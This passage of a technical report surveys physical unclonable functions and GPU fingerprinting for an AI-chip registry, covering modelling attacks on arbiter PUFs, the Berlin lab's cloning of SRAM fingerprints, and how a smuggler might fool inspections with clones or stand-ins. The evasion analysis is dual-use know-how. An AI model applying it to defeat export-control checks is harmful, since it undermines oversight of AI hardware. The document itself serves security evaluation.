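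According to Fei and colleagues, the 2022 attacks needed 2,000 examples to exceed 90 percent accuracy on a single arbiter, 30,000 on four combined, 2 million on six and 20 million on seven. An attack that Fei and other colleagues published in 2024 needed 2.4 million for seven. These counts are hard to compare with older ones. Rührmair and colleagues needed only 200,000 simulated examples for six arbiters, but their attack took 31 hours of computing. Extra examples can probably shorten the computation, so a low count doesn't prove that an attack is more efficient overall.

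### Designs that still claim resistance

Researchers keep proposing new designs. *A Novel FPGA Delay Structure to Improve Ease of Implementation* (2026), a November paper on arbiter PUFs, cites at least five earlier works whose titles include claims of security against modelling or machine learning, including one on the Interpose PUF.

A PUF's designers usually run the first tests on it, and Fei and colleagues explain why those tests can mislead. Attack software has to suit the structure of the PUF, so software built for older designs may fail on a new one only because nobody has adapted it. Accuracy also tends to stay between 50 and 60 percent until the attack has enough data and a suitable model, then quickly pass 90 percent. A result near 50 percent can therefore mean either that the responses are unpredictable or that the tester stopped too early.

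*Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) reports that every model tested memorised the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. This could mean that the PUF is secure or that the models had too few training examples. The paper's benchmark is also weak, because it lists attacks on XOR arbiter PUFs as 70 to 85 percent accurate, although Rührmair and colleagues had reached 99 percent on five-arbiter hardware by 2013.

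The other design is for packages that hold several chips on a shared layer of silicon, the interposer. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026), in *InterPUF*, put a PUF in the interposer's wiring and found that, on simulated hardware, machine-learning attacks predicted about 47 percent of its responses, no better than guessing. No outside group appears to have published a test of either design's resistance to attack.

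The *configurable tristate PUF*, or CT PUF, has been public for longer. It switches between several kinds of circuit depending on the challenge and combines their outputs. Fei and colleagues knew of no successful attack on it as of January 2026, but they concluded that it was not secure. They simulated more than a million random instances and found that one known response revealed a measurable amount about others, whereas in a perfect design it would reveal nothing.

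The calculation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it measures how much information the responses leak but not how much computing an attacker would need to use it. In Fei and colleagues' own results, the leak hardly shrinks beyond five combined arbiters, while the number of examples that real attacks need keeps growing exponentially. The leak is a good reason to expect an attack on the CT PUF, but it doesn't show how much data and computing it would take.

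A mathematical proof of security is probably out of reach as well. Wisiol and colleagues argue that an unconditional proof for PUFs of this kind would seem to imply that P differs from NP, a central conjecture of computer science. Ordinary ciphers have no such proof either, and people trust them because years of expert attacks have failed. Wisiol and colleagues expect strong PUFs to earn trust the same way eventually, after more rounds of designs and attacks. The record so far is poor. The Interpose PUF was broken, and Fei and colleagues mention a feed-forward design from 2020 that was broken in 2024.

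### What the defences give up

A designer who can't make the responses unpredictable can try to keep attackers from collecting them. Tashdid and colleagues list three ways to do so: release fewer responses, hash the challenges, and keep the raw responses on the chip.

Limiting the number of queries also limits the number of identity checks. Suppose a registry checks a chip once a month, using 256 response bits each time. After three checks, an eavesdropper would have enough data to model a single 64-stage arbiter with about 95 percent accuracy. After five years, they would have about 15,000 examples. That is more than the 12,000 Rührmair and colleagues needed for four simulated arbiters, but far fewer than the 80,000 they needed for five.

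An accelerator's owner can query the chip directly, without eavesdropping. To limit those queries, the chip itself would have to count them, refuse any beyond the limit, and keep the count through a restart. That takes permanent memory that the owner can't reset, which is one of the things a PUF was supposed to make unnecessary. A buyer could also use up the allowed queries, deliberately or by accident, and leave a genuine chip unable to identify itself.

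Hiding the responses is a stronger defence. In a *controlled PUF*, the chip passes its responses through a one-way hash function, so nobody can recover them from the output. Rührmair and colleagues say that this stops modelling attacks by anyone who can't measure signals inside the chip. But the chip must correct errors in the responses before hashing them, which requires extra circuits and helper data. Becker warned that the helper data can reveal which responses are unstable, which is enough for an attack.

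The hash also has to include a fresh random number for each query. *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025) notes that without one, an attacker who controls the challenges could reconstruct the full response of an SRAM PUF by comparing hashes.

Another approach is to use *authenticated challenges*, where the chip responds only if the challenge carries valid proof that it came from the registry. This stops the owner from querying the chip at will, but eavesdroppers can still see the replies to legitimate checks. The chip also needs circuits to verify the proof, and independent inspectors can't test the chip without the registry's cooperation.

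A related defence has the chip and the checker choose each challenge together, so that neither can repeat one. This blocks attacks that rely on inconsistent responses. But Becker points out that because nobody chose the challenge in advance, the checker can't look up a recorded answer and usually needs a software model of the PUF. Anyone who steals that model can impersonate the chip. The tags that Becker cloned had a version of this weakness, because each tag stored its own model in encrypted form and every offline reader held the decryption key.

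For an AI chip registry, this is a serious disadvantage compared with embedded keys. A registry that checks signatures needs only public data, so a thief who copied its database couldn't impersonate any chip. If it instead stored recorded responses or software models, it would have to keep them secret for years and could share them only with inspectors it trusted not to make clones.

The circuits for hashing and error correction are less of a burden for accelerators, which have plenty of room for them, than for tags that sell for a few cents. Nvidia's H100 already signs messages with an embedded key. Once a chip can hash, sign and verify, a strong PUF adds little beyond what the signature provides.

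### Why weak PUFs are less exposed

A weak PUF avoids modelling attacks if its response never leaves the chip, because the attacker has no examples to learn from. The attacker sees only signatures or other messages made with a key that the chip derives from the response, and would have to break the cryptography to recover the response from them.

SRAM's structure also makes prediction harder. An arbiter PUF's responses all depend on the same 64 leads, but each SRAM cell has its own mismatch, so knowing the start-up values of a thousand cells does little to help predict the next one, beyond revealing any shared bias. If the chip sends its raw start-up pattern to an inspector, however, an eavesdropper can replay it. Fingerprints that software reads from a GPU also leave the chip, so judging whether someone could simulate them requires separate evidence.

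Rührmair and colleagues describe a rare exception. Some designs build a weak PUF from a strong one by deriving a key from its responses to a few challenges. If an attacker can collect many responses from the hidden circuit and later learns which challenges the key uses, a model can predict the key. The attack requires probes inside the chip or malicious software with access to the circuit, and such an attacker could also defeat many other ways of storing a key.

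Rührmair and colleagues also caution that resistance to modelling doesn't make weak PUFs more secure overall. Someone with the right equipment may be able to read the response directly from the memory and, for some weak PUFs, physically copy the PUF.

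## Copying a memory fingerprint in the laboratory

The start-up values of SRAM are hard to predict, but someone with the right laboratory equipment can read them from the cells. In 2013 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin read these values from one chip and altered a second chip so that it started up with the same values. They called the second chip a clone, though whether it counts as one depends on the definition.

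### What "unclonable" covers

A clone can be a chip that a factory has made identical to another. It can also be a *physical clone*, an ordinary chip that someone has altered after manufacture to give the same responses. A *digital clone* is software or a device that sends recorded or predicted responses, like the card that Becker programmed to impersonate an RFID tag.

"Unclonable" has always meant that a manufacturer cannot make two identical PUFs, and formal definitions usually rule out physical clones of an existing PUF too. *Security of PUFs*, a conference tutorial (Ganji, Tajik and colleagues, 2019), gives the standard requirement that, given one PUF, it must be hard to build a different one that gives nearly the same response to every challenge.

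The earliest definition of unclonability, written for transparent tokens that scatter laser light, also covered digital clones by requiring that responses be hard to simulate. Later work mostly treats this requirement as a separate property, unpredictability. Armknecht, Maes and colleagues explicitly exclude digital clones from unclonability in *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions*, because they think only safeguards outside the PUF can stop them.

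Even the original device may not always reproduce its own fingerprint, so Armknecht and colleagues measure a copy against the original's reliability. A second device is a δ-clone if, for every relevant challenge, it reproduces the original's enrolled output with probability at least δ · ρ, where ρ is the probability that the original reproduces that output. A perfect copy has δ = 1.

They used this measure to calculate how often an honest factory would make matching chips by accident. They assumed 255-bit SRAM responses, a pessimistic between-chip distance of 40 percent, an error rate of 12 percent and a code that corrects up to 59 wrong bits. The probability that two chips would differ in 50 bits or fewer was 2.7 in 10¹². Even if they did, one chip would produce the other's corrected output only 11 percent of the time.

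Deliberate cloning is much harder to quantify, because nobody can list every capability an attacker might have. Armknecht and colleagues suggest measuring resistance by the cost and effort of the best known attack. By that standard, "unclonable" means costly and difficult to copy, and better equipment can make copying cheaper and easier.

### The Berlin experiments

The Berlin team first read a fingerprint using the kind of infrared instruments that chipmakers use for *failure analysis*, which means finding out why a chip is faulty. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the team could look through the back of a chip, where no wiring blocks the view. An attacker would need to have the chip in hand, open its package and keep it at least partly powered.

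Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, reproduced a chip's fingerprint on a second chip by editing the second chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, an instrument that removes or deposits material at a scale of nanometres. The two chips gave identical responses, and the researchers believed they had made the first physical clone of a PUF. In a cruder version, each altered cell could hold only one value, so it no longer worked as memory.

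Later that year the team presented a way to read memory with a laser in a single scan. In the conference slides *Invasive PUF Analysis*, Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) report reading about 4,000 bits of start-up memory from one microcontroller and about 7,200 from another. They also illustrate the earlier clone with 16 cells and describe its memory as fully functional. The team read memory in a commercial Infineon smartcard chip as well, but Nedospasov said in a talk at the 2013 Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, that they hadn't taken that work to its final stage, according to a transcript by C3Subtitles.

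The team built its own demonstration PUFs on ordinary microcontrollers, so it knew which cells formed the response and faced none of the defences that a maker of security chips might add. The chips were also old designs. One, the ATMega328P used in the Arduino Uno hobby board, is made on a 600 nm process, a technology that was new in the mid-1990s.

Helfmeier and colleagues concluded that SRAM is poorly suited to being a PUF because its cells are compact, have standard connections and tolerate changes in their surroundings, which makes them easier to copy. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013), a conference paper, concludes that SRAM PUFs are only marginally better than conventional ways of storing a key. SRAM PUFs do have one advantage over fuses, which hold their contents with the power off. An SRAM fingerprint appears only when the memory has power, so an attacker has to work on a live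 chip.

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues write in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014) that people generally assume PUFs are *tamper-evident* but seldom check. A PUF is tamper-evident if physical interference changes its response and so destroys any key derived from it. They report that an attacker can remove up to 99 percent of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM response. Manufacturers want fingerprints that barely react to their surroundings, and a registry would too, but such fingerprints also react less to tampering.

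### Smaller transistors and accelerator packages

Arbiter PUFs are vulnerable to physical reading too. Tajik and Dietz (2015) report extracting an arbiter PUF's internal delays from the light its transistors emit, without needing to know any of its responses. Defences that hide the responses would therefore not stop this attack. The published experiments cover these chips:

| PUF | Chip | Process | Result | Source |
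|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | ATMega328P microcontroller | about 600 nm | About 4,000 bits read | Nedospasov and colleagues |
| SRAM | ATXMega128A1 microcontroller | about 300 nm | About 7,200 bits read | Nedospasov and colleagues |
| SRAM | MSP430 microcontroller | 180 nm | Full response read | Helfmeier and colleagues |
| Arbiter | Programmable logic chip | 180 nm | Internal delays extracted | Tajik and Dietz |
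| Arbiter | FPGA | 60 nm | Exploratory measurements | Tajik and Dietz |

In his talk, Nedospasov expected no problem at 90 nm and more difficulty at 45 nm. Nvidia's H100 is several generations beyond 45 nm. The smallest SRAM cell in TSMC's 5 nm generation covers about 0.021 square micrometres, or roughly 0.15 micrometres across. The laser in the 2014 experiment had a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres, about nine times that width, so the same equipment would probably blur many cells together. An ion beam would also have to hit far smaller transistors.

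This is an inference from size. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to clone an SRAM PUF on a 5 nm chip. Better equipment than the Berlin team had in 2013 presumably exists, because chipmakers need failure-analysis tools that work on their newest products.

The packaging probably helps the attacker. Manufacturers mount large processors face down, so the back of the silicon faces up and the wiring lies underneath, along with any protective mesh like the ones smartcard makers place over the wiring. Nedospasov said this makes smartphone processors easier to open from the back, and Nvidia mounts its data-centre GPUs the same way.

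Heat could be a bigger obstacle. Nedospasov noted that a thinned chip may run a little warmer because the removed silicon helped carry heat away. That hardly matters for a microcontroller, but an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and might not survive a full workload after thinning.

### Countermeasures

Lai, Huang and Lee (2022) propose including unstable cells in the fingerprint. An ion beam can push a cell towards 0 or 1, but it is much harder to balance a cell's transistors so precisely that noise determines the value at every start-up.

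In their simpler method, the chip starts its memory 16 times. A response bit is 1 if the cell gave the same value every time and 0 otherwise. At enrolment they keep only cells that never changed and cells that gave each value at least three times. They need that margin because a cell that departs from its usual value in 3 of 16 start-ups would still look stable in about 3.6 percent of checks, compared with about 0.003 percent for a perfectly balanced cell.

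Tests of the method on five commercial memory chips between 0 and 100 °C gave average error rates of 1.4 percent for the stable cells and 2.5 percent for the unstable ones. After five hours of accelerated ageing, the rates were 1.5 and 2.3 percent. Between 14 and 20 percent of cells passed the selection, so about 1,000 cells would give a 128-bit response.

A more elaborate version cuts the power for 0.7 seconds and then reads the memory. At that point, some cells have returned to their preferred value and others still hold the last value written to them. The error rates fell to 0.06 percent for the first group and 0.36 percent for the second, but at 0 °C too few cells were usable.

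These are good results for reliability. The evidence that the fingerprints resist cloning is weaker, because Lai and colleagues reasoned from how ion-beam editing works and didn't try to make a copy. Their argument also covers only physical clones. Someone who found out which cells were unstable could still program another device to send the right answers. The chip also has to control the memory's power supply at every check, so an accelerator would probably need a separate block of memory for the fingerprint.

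Helfmeier and colleagues favour PUFs whose responses change when they are damaged. In a *coating PUF*, sensors in the chip measure a coating of randomly mixed material, so cutting into the coating changes the response. Armknecht and colleagues note that the coating adds a costly step to manufacturing, and that the number of sensors limits how much information the fingerprint can hold.

The back of the chip remains the weak point. *On the Physical Security of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Tajik, 2019) presents a prototype sensor that detects optical probing. Amini writes in a dissertation at the Technical University of Berlin that the back lacks proper, affordable protection against optical and ion-beam attacks. All these defences must be built in during design or manufacturing, so they can't protect accelerators that Nvidia has already sold.

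### What copying would cost a smuggler

Making one clone in a laboratory shows that copying is possible, but a smuggler would need hundreds or thousands of clones. No published study appears to estimate how much each would cost, although the experiments suggest what the main expenses would be.

Every chip has a different fingerprint, so the smuggler would have to open and read each original, then edit another chip to match it. The fingerprints of two random chips differ in about half their bits, so with a 256-bit fingerprint, a thousand exact copies would take about 128,000 successful edits. Reading also risks destroying the original, which is the chip the smuggler wants to sell. If an accelerator were worth $30,000 and one in five didn't survive, the losses alone would average $6,000 for each chip read.

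A copy is hardest to make when the edited chip must also work as an accelerator, for instance to give a smuggled chip the identity of a legally exported one. The edited chip would then have to run at full load for years. A more likely use is a stand-in that takes a diverted chip's place in the rack and only has to pass inspection.

Random sampling forces a smuggler to clone the fingerprints of nearly all the missing chips. Suppose a site lists 1,000 accelerators and the owner has diverted 370, close to the unaccounted-for share in the Megaspeed figures. An inspector picks ten entries at random and checks those chips' fingerprints. To keep the chance of detection below 10 percent, the owner would need clones for about 360 of the missing chips. Leaving the other ten without clones gives a detection chance of 1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰, just under 0.1.

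But this protection depends on how the inspector takes the reading. If the chip only has to transmit its fingerprint, or sign with a key derived from it, an attacker can fool the inspector with a digital clone or an extracted key on cheap hardware. Physical clones matter mainly when the inspector measures the memory directly, with equipment that the owner doesn't control.

For a commercial smuggler, copying a fingerprint in the laboratory looks like a poor investment compared with copied labels, forged certificates and shell companies. But a government might pay for a few clones to hide a few important chips, and one with a domestic chip industry probably already has access to failure-analysis laboratories.

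An inspector could make the attack even more expensive by also requiring the chip to finish a calculation in a time that only that model of accelerator can achieve. A cheap stand-in would fail, so the owner would need a working accelerator of the same model to cover for each one diverted, and would gain nothing from the swap.

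## Fingerprints read from Nvidia GPUs, 2015 to 2026

A registry would have to use ordinary software to fingerprint accelerators that Nvidia has already sold. Researchers have tried this on Nvidia GPUs since 2015, but mostly on consumer graphics cards, and several of them were studying how websites could track people. Few compared GPUs of the same model, as a chip registry would need to.

### Start-up memory on an old graphics card

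Processors contain a lot of SRAM, so its start-up values are the obvious fingerprint. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) searched for them in desktop hardware in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*. On an AMD processor, they changed the earliest software that runs at boot, but the processor still cleared its registers and cache before any program could read them.

The Nvidia GTX 295, a consumer card with two GPUs, was easier to read. Each GPU has 30 processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, each with 16 kilobytes of fast shared memory. A short program copied out 490,800 of a GPU's 491,520 bytes of this memory. When the researchers overwrote the memory and reset the GPU, a pattern close to the original returned, as expected of SRAM start-up values.

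The study covered 17 GPUs of this model. In 18 measurements of one GPU, later readings differed from the enrolled reading in about 5 percent of bits. Readings from different GPUs differed in 40 to 60 percent of bits, so the 17 were easy to tell apart.

The 40 to 60 percent range is wider than independent, unbiased bits would produce. One processing unit's memory holds about 131,000 bits, so two units would then differ in half of them, give or take about half a percentage point. A spread of ten points either way suggests that many bits are correlated, so each unit's memory may distinguish chips only about as well as a few hundred independent bits would. That is probably still enough for a registry, because the error rate is low and each GPU has 30 such memories.

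The fingerprint disappeared when the researchers switched to a different version of Nvidia's driver, the software that lets the operating system control the GPU. The new driver appeared to clear large parts of the memory at start-up. The same tests failed on a newer Nvidia card and never worked on cards from ATI, Nvidia's main rival. Van Aubel and colleagues suspected that the vendors were suppressing the effect on purpose. Vendors have a good reason to clear memory, because this stops one program from reading data that another has left behind. A registry built on this fingerprint would therefore need Nvidia's help to keep it readable, because a routine driver update could remove it.

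Van Aubel and colleagues also warned that anyone with administrator access to a computer could read its fingerprint and use it to impersonate the machine. In a data centre, the administrator works for the chip's owner. The researchers thought the best remedy was a new processor instruction that would use the fingerprint inside the chip without revealing it to software, but only the vendor could add one.

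### Core speeds and calculation errors

The cores of a GPU also run at slightly different speeds. In *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations*, Li, Fu and Luo (2015) proposed measuring the speeds of 128 of the 2,880 cores in an Nvidia GPU and turning each speed into two bits, for a 256-bit fingerprint. Their design needs an extra timing circuit in every core, so it could only work on future GPUs, and they had not yet built it. They noted that wear would slow the cores and change the fingerprint, and that the fingerprint couldn't be used directly for authentication because anyone who saw the 256 bits could store them in another device.

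*G-PUF* (Forlin, Husemann and colleagues, 2020) is meant for generating keys and authenticating devices, and needs no extra circuits. It is written entirely in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general-purpose programs on its GPUs. The program makes the GPU multiply matrices at a clock speed high enough to cause errors, and the pattern of errors is the fingerprint.

G-PUF reproduced its responses with 90.09 percent reliability, a bit error rate of about 10 percent. That is within the range that SRAM fingerprints reach when the temperature changes, and error correction can handle it. The evidence that G-PUF can tell GPUs apart is less clear. Forlin and colleagues report a "uniformity" of 55.61 percent, a term that normally means the share of 1s in a response. In their 2026 survey of software PUFs, Li and Merchant list the same number as the between-chip distance. If it is the share of 1s,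 it does not show whether two GPUs give different responses.

An inspector would also have to run the owner's accelerators outside their rated speed, which few data centres are likely to welcome.

### Identifying visitors to a website

Many websites recognise returning visitors by *browser fingerprinting*, which combines details such as the browser version, installed fonts and screen size. The method fails when those details change, and it can't distinguish identical computers. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) uses the GPU to address these problems. A script on a web page asks the GPU to draw a set of points, gives one part of the GPU much more work than the rest, and times the drawing. Repeating this for different parts produces a list of times that reflects small speed differences inside the chip. The idea comes from the arbiter PUF (physical unclonable function).

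The researchers tested the method on sets of identical devices in the laboratory, then on more than 2,500 volunteers' devices, which sent almost 371,000 fingerprints over several months. Adding the GPU measurement to the best existing tracking algorithm increased the median time it could track a device by up to 67 percent.

This is a good result for a tracker, but a registry needs much more. The volunteers' devices had 1,605 different GPU configurations, an average of fewer than two devices each, so ordinary details already separated many of them and the timing only had to help with the rest. The times also vary from run to run because the web page can't control what else the computer is doing.

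In 2025 two teams fingerprinted GPUs using races between threads (small tasks that run at the same time) instead of timing. Both used WebGPU, a newer browser interface that gives web pages more direct access to the GPU, to make many threads compete for a shared piece of memory, then recorded the order in which the threads reached it. The order depends partly on small differences between chips.

Laor and Oren, in *LockedApart*, tested six identical computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 GPUs and four identical Samsung phones. Their method was up to 1.8 times as accurate as DrawnApart and up to 310 times as fast. At best, it identified the right device about 60 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing among six computers. They left the effect of time to later work.

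In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) fingerprinted devices by having GPU threads race to add 1 to a shared counter. A classifier picked the right device out of 500 in 70 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for guessing. In tests on more than 2 million fingerprints, accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. If the 500 devices included different GPU models, as website visitors' devices usually do, part of that accuracy comes from telling models apart.

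Both teams wanted to warn people about a privacy risk. A tracker who is right 70 percent of the time seriously threatens privacy, but that accuracy is too low for an inspector if it means wrongly accusing three owners in ten.

### Cache timing on newer GPUs

Faruk Alpay, a computer engineer at Bahçeşehir University in Istanbul, coauthored two papers in June 2026 on a different kind of timing. A GPU's processing units share a large, fast memory called the *L2 cache*, which is divided into slices spread across the chip. Data arrives sooner from a nearby slice than from a distant one, so a program can map how long each unit waits.

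Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, mapped L2 cache latency on the L40, a data-centre GPU. Latency ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles depending on the streaming multiprocessor and the cache slice, and repeated measurements typically varied by less than 0.01 cycles. The map did not change after an hour at full load. They then measured another L40 in a different machine. The two chips had almost identical average latencies, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the chips apart every time.

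Two chips are too few to show what causes the difference, which affects how many chips the maps could tell apart. The design behind the L40 has 144 processing units, of which the L40 uses 142. Chipmakers often switch off a few units so that they can sell chips with small defects, and which units are off can vary from chip to chip. If the maps mainly reflected which two units are off, there could be at most 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 different maps, and in a registry of millions of chips, hundreds would share each map on average. Finer differences between transistors would allow far more variety, but showing that the maps capture them would require measuring many L40s.

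*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) adapted the idea for customers who rent GPUs and can't inspect them. The customer would run the timing program to check that the provider has supplied the promised model and has not swapped the chip since. Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. In the longest test, they ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and mapped it about once a minute. Every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the original.

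Their method also told an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units, so the result doesn't show that the method can tell apart chips of the same model. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on earlier work to support that claim. The evidence that GPU models can be told apart is stronger. Their program found a single cache in the V100, a cache split into two halves in the H200, and two joined pieces of silicon in the B200, where a request that crossed the join took 30 cycles longer. These differences would make it easy to catch a provider that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100.

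Some methods can identify only a GPU's model. GPUs of different designs round arithmetic results slightly differently, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using these differences to check that a remote computer has an approved type of GPU. The method is not meant to distinguish GPUs of the same model, which round identically, so a registry could not use it to detect that somebody had replaced one H200 with another.

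Alpay and Alpay also tried to locate the GPUs by timing replies from the computers that held them, using RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at known places. For the B200, 169 devices got a reply, and one reading was discarded as physically impossible. The other 168 placed the computer within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. For the V100, which had fewer devices nearby, the figure was 270 kilometres.

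However, the host computer sent the replies without involving the GPU. The researchers combine the location and the fingerprint in one record and seal it with a cryptographic hash, which shows whether anyone has altered the record since, but not whether the GPU was in the same building as the computer that replied. They argue that the fingerprint stops a buyer from using a stand-in at the approved site, but it can do that only if the chip has to produce the fingerprint within the timed exchange. They describe the method as suitable for hosts that cooperate, and don't claim that it defends against a determined owner.

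### Fingerprints in place of keys

In May 2026, Tee and Happel proposed putting the fingerprint inside the timed exchange. They start from the fact that ping-based location verification relies on embedded keys. Nvidia did not design the system that holds those keys to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A chip that identified itself by its physical behaviour would have no key to extract.

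An owner could replay a fixed fingerprint, so Tee and Happel need one that changes with a *seed*, an arbitrary number that the server chooses. In PUF terms the seed is the challenge and the fingerprint is the response. The scheme works like this:

1. Before a chip is sold, the registrar runs the fingerprinting program on it with many random seeds and records the results. Tee and Happel call this registration, and it is a form of enrolment.
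2. After the sale, a trusted server sends the chip one of those seeds, which it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the result.
4. The server compares the result with the record for that chip and seed, and checks that the reply arrived in time.

The program is a refined version of Hohentanner and colleagues' race to a shared counter. Threads on all the GPU's processing units compete to add 1 to the counter, and each records the value it found. These values show the order in which the threads reached the counter, and together they form the fingerprint. The seed determines which thread on each unit competes and how long it waits before starting, so a different seed produces a different race. Tee and Happel made the result more repeatable by letting only one thread per unit compete at a time and by running many rounds.

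They tested it on 24 Nvidia H200 data-centre accelerators rented through the marketplace Vast.ai. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks, and averaged the results over the possible splits.

The matching method compared each check with every registered run that used the same seed, added up the differences between the two lists of numbers position by position, and picked the GPU with the smallest total. It identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 percent), compared with about 4 percent for guessing. The errors came from occasional runs that were unusually far from the same GPU's other runs. Taking two check runs and keeping whichever matched better raised accuracy to 100 percent (interval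 98.5 to 100 percent).

In a separate test of eight GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct, as the scheme requires.

These experiments compared Nvidia GPUs of the same model:

| Study | GPUs | What the software read | Result | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Aubel and colleagues | 17 GTX 295 | Start-up memory | 5% of bits differ on one GPU, 40 to 60% between GPUs | Finding identifiers and random numbers in ordinary hardware |
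| Laor and Oren | 6 GTX 1650 | Order in which threads reached a lock | About 60% identified at best | Showing a privacy risk |
| Alpay and Başaran | 2 L40 | Waiting times for the cache | 100% identified | Mapping the cache |
| Tee and Happel | 24 H200 | Order in which threads reached a counter | 98.8% from one run, 100% from two | Checking the location of AI chips |

### From 24 chips to millions

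The result is good for a prototype, which is all Tee and Happel claim. They write that researchers would have to test the program on more GPUs and seeds, and would probably need more fingerprints from each chip to keep the accuracy high.

The 24 chips form 276 pairs. Even if none of these pairs looked alike, up to about 1 percent of pairs in the wider population still could. An inspector who compared an unlabelled chip with ten million records could then face as many as 100,000 plausible matches. The true figure may be far lower, but 24 chips are too few to show this.

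The confidence intervals are also narrower than the evidence justifies for a registry. They are about as wide as they would be for 480 independent runs and 240 independent pairs of runs, but repeated runs on one chip are not independent evidence about other chips. The 24 H200s might not have included any from a batch with unusually noisy fingerprints.

The test always chose the closest of 24 known GPUs, whereas an inspector using a registry must accept or reject an owner's claim that a chip is a particular registered one. This requires a threshold, which Tee and Happel did not set, and as with any PUF, the threshold trades false rejections against false acceptances. If a single run went wrong for 1.2 percent of genuine chips, one round of checks on a million chips would produce 12,000 false alarms. Using two runs would reduce that number, but the confidence interval would still include a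 true failure rate of 1.5 percent.

Registration takes machine time as well. Eight runs of 2.9 seconds take about 23 seconds for each seed, and the server can use each seed only once. Monthly checks by a single server for five years would need 60 seeds, or 23 minutes on each chip. Daily checks by three servers over the same period would need almost 5,500 seeds, or about 35 hours on each chip before it could leave the factory. The registry would have to keep the results secret, as with any stored PUF responses.

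Tee and Happel say that researchers also still need to establish whether the fingerprints survive changes in temperature, power cycling, transport and the lifetime of the GPU. They suggest correcting for any drift or registering each chip under several sets of conditions, which would multiply the registration time. The six-hour test of the RTX 5090 is somewhat reassuring, but it measured a different property of a different chip. Thread order may also depend on software. Van Aubel and colleagues lost their fingerprint to a driver update, and a registry would have to check whether a new driver changes the thread order.

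Tee and Happel point out that their program needs no new hardware, so regulators could deploy it immediately. This applies only to chips still at the factory, because chips must be registered before they are sold.

### Seconds against milliseconds

In an ordinary ping check the chip signs a short message, and the time this takes is small compared with the journey. In Tee and Happel's scheme the server has to subtract the time the chip needs to produce the fingerprint. If the reply arrives after time t, and r is the shortest time in which anyone could have produced the fingerprint, the chip is at most this far away:

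d = c · (t − r) / 2

Here c is the speed of the signal, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of error in r changes the distance by about 100 kilometres. The program takes about 2.9 seconds, so an error of 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, changes the distance by about 2,900 kilometres.

To rule out Hainan, a server in Kuala Lumpur has to detect a round trip of about 19 milliseconds in fibre, which is 0.7 percent of the program's running time. The check works only if the running time is known more precisely than that. GPUs change their own clock speed as they heat up or reach their power limit, so a 0.7 percent variation would not be surprising. Tee and Happel do not report how much the running time varied. Their more accurate version runs the program twice, which would double the running time and the possible error.

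Natural variation in running time is easier to deal with than deliberate manipulation by a chip's owner. Tee and Happel write that an inconsistent running time would let an owner hide the extra delay from moving a chip within the normal variation. Even if the running time were consistent, an owner might find a quicker way to run the program, or run the GPU above its normal speed, and use the time saved to offset the delay. An owner who finished 7 percent sooner than the server thought possible would gain about 200 milliseconds, enough for a signal to reach the opposite side of the Earth and return, so timing would put no limit on the chip's location.

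The scheme could still identify a chip without locating it, because the difference between a 2.9-second and a 3.1-second answer wouldn't matter to an inspector standing next to the server. The long running time is a problem only for remote checks, which are the purpose of the proposal.

Other PUFs that software can read are much faster. Li and Merchant give response times of roughly 3 to 90 milliseconds for PUFs that read a computer's main memory too quickly and record the errors, and microseconds for PUFs that push a processor's circuits beyond their safe speed, the group that includes G-PUF. A 1 percent error in 3 milliseconds corresponds to only 3 kilometres. But these methods need control over the memory timing, clock speed or voltage, which many platforms don't allow.

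### Could someone simulate the chip?

Tee and Happel's last requirement is the hardest to test. It must be impossible to produce the right fingerprint in the expected time without live access to the chip, whether by simulating it, predicting its outputs or modelling it in some other way. This must hold even for someone who has the fingerprinting program and other GPUs' outputs for the same seed.

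Tanja Lange of Eindhoven, who led an earlier project on identifying graphics cards by their manufacturing differences, had already raised this problem. According to Threatpost's *Authentication Implications in Uniquely Identifiable Graphics Cards*, Lange was confident that nobody could copy a GPU exactly, but thought it was harder to say whether software could imitate the differences in behaviour. Lange said the project had not yet found a way to guarantee that the other party was a real GPU.

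Tee and Happel report that they have not found one either. They did no adversarial testing, and think that establishing security would take several rounds of attack and redesign. Strong PUFs give reason for caution, because researchers have used modelling attacks to break several that their designers thought safe. An accelerator's owner could collect examples from the chip for as long as they liked, at about 30,000 runs a day.

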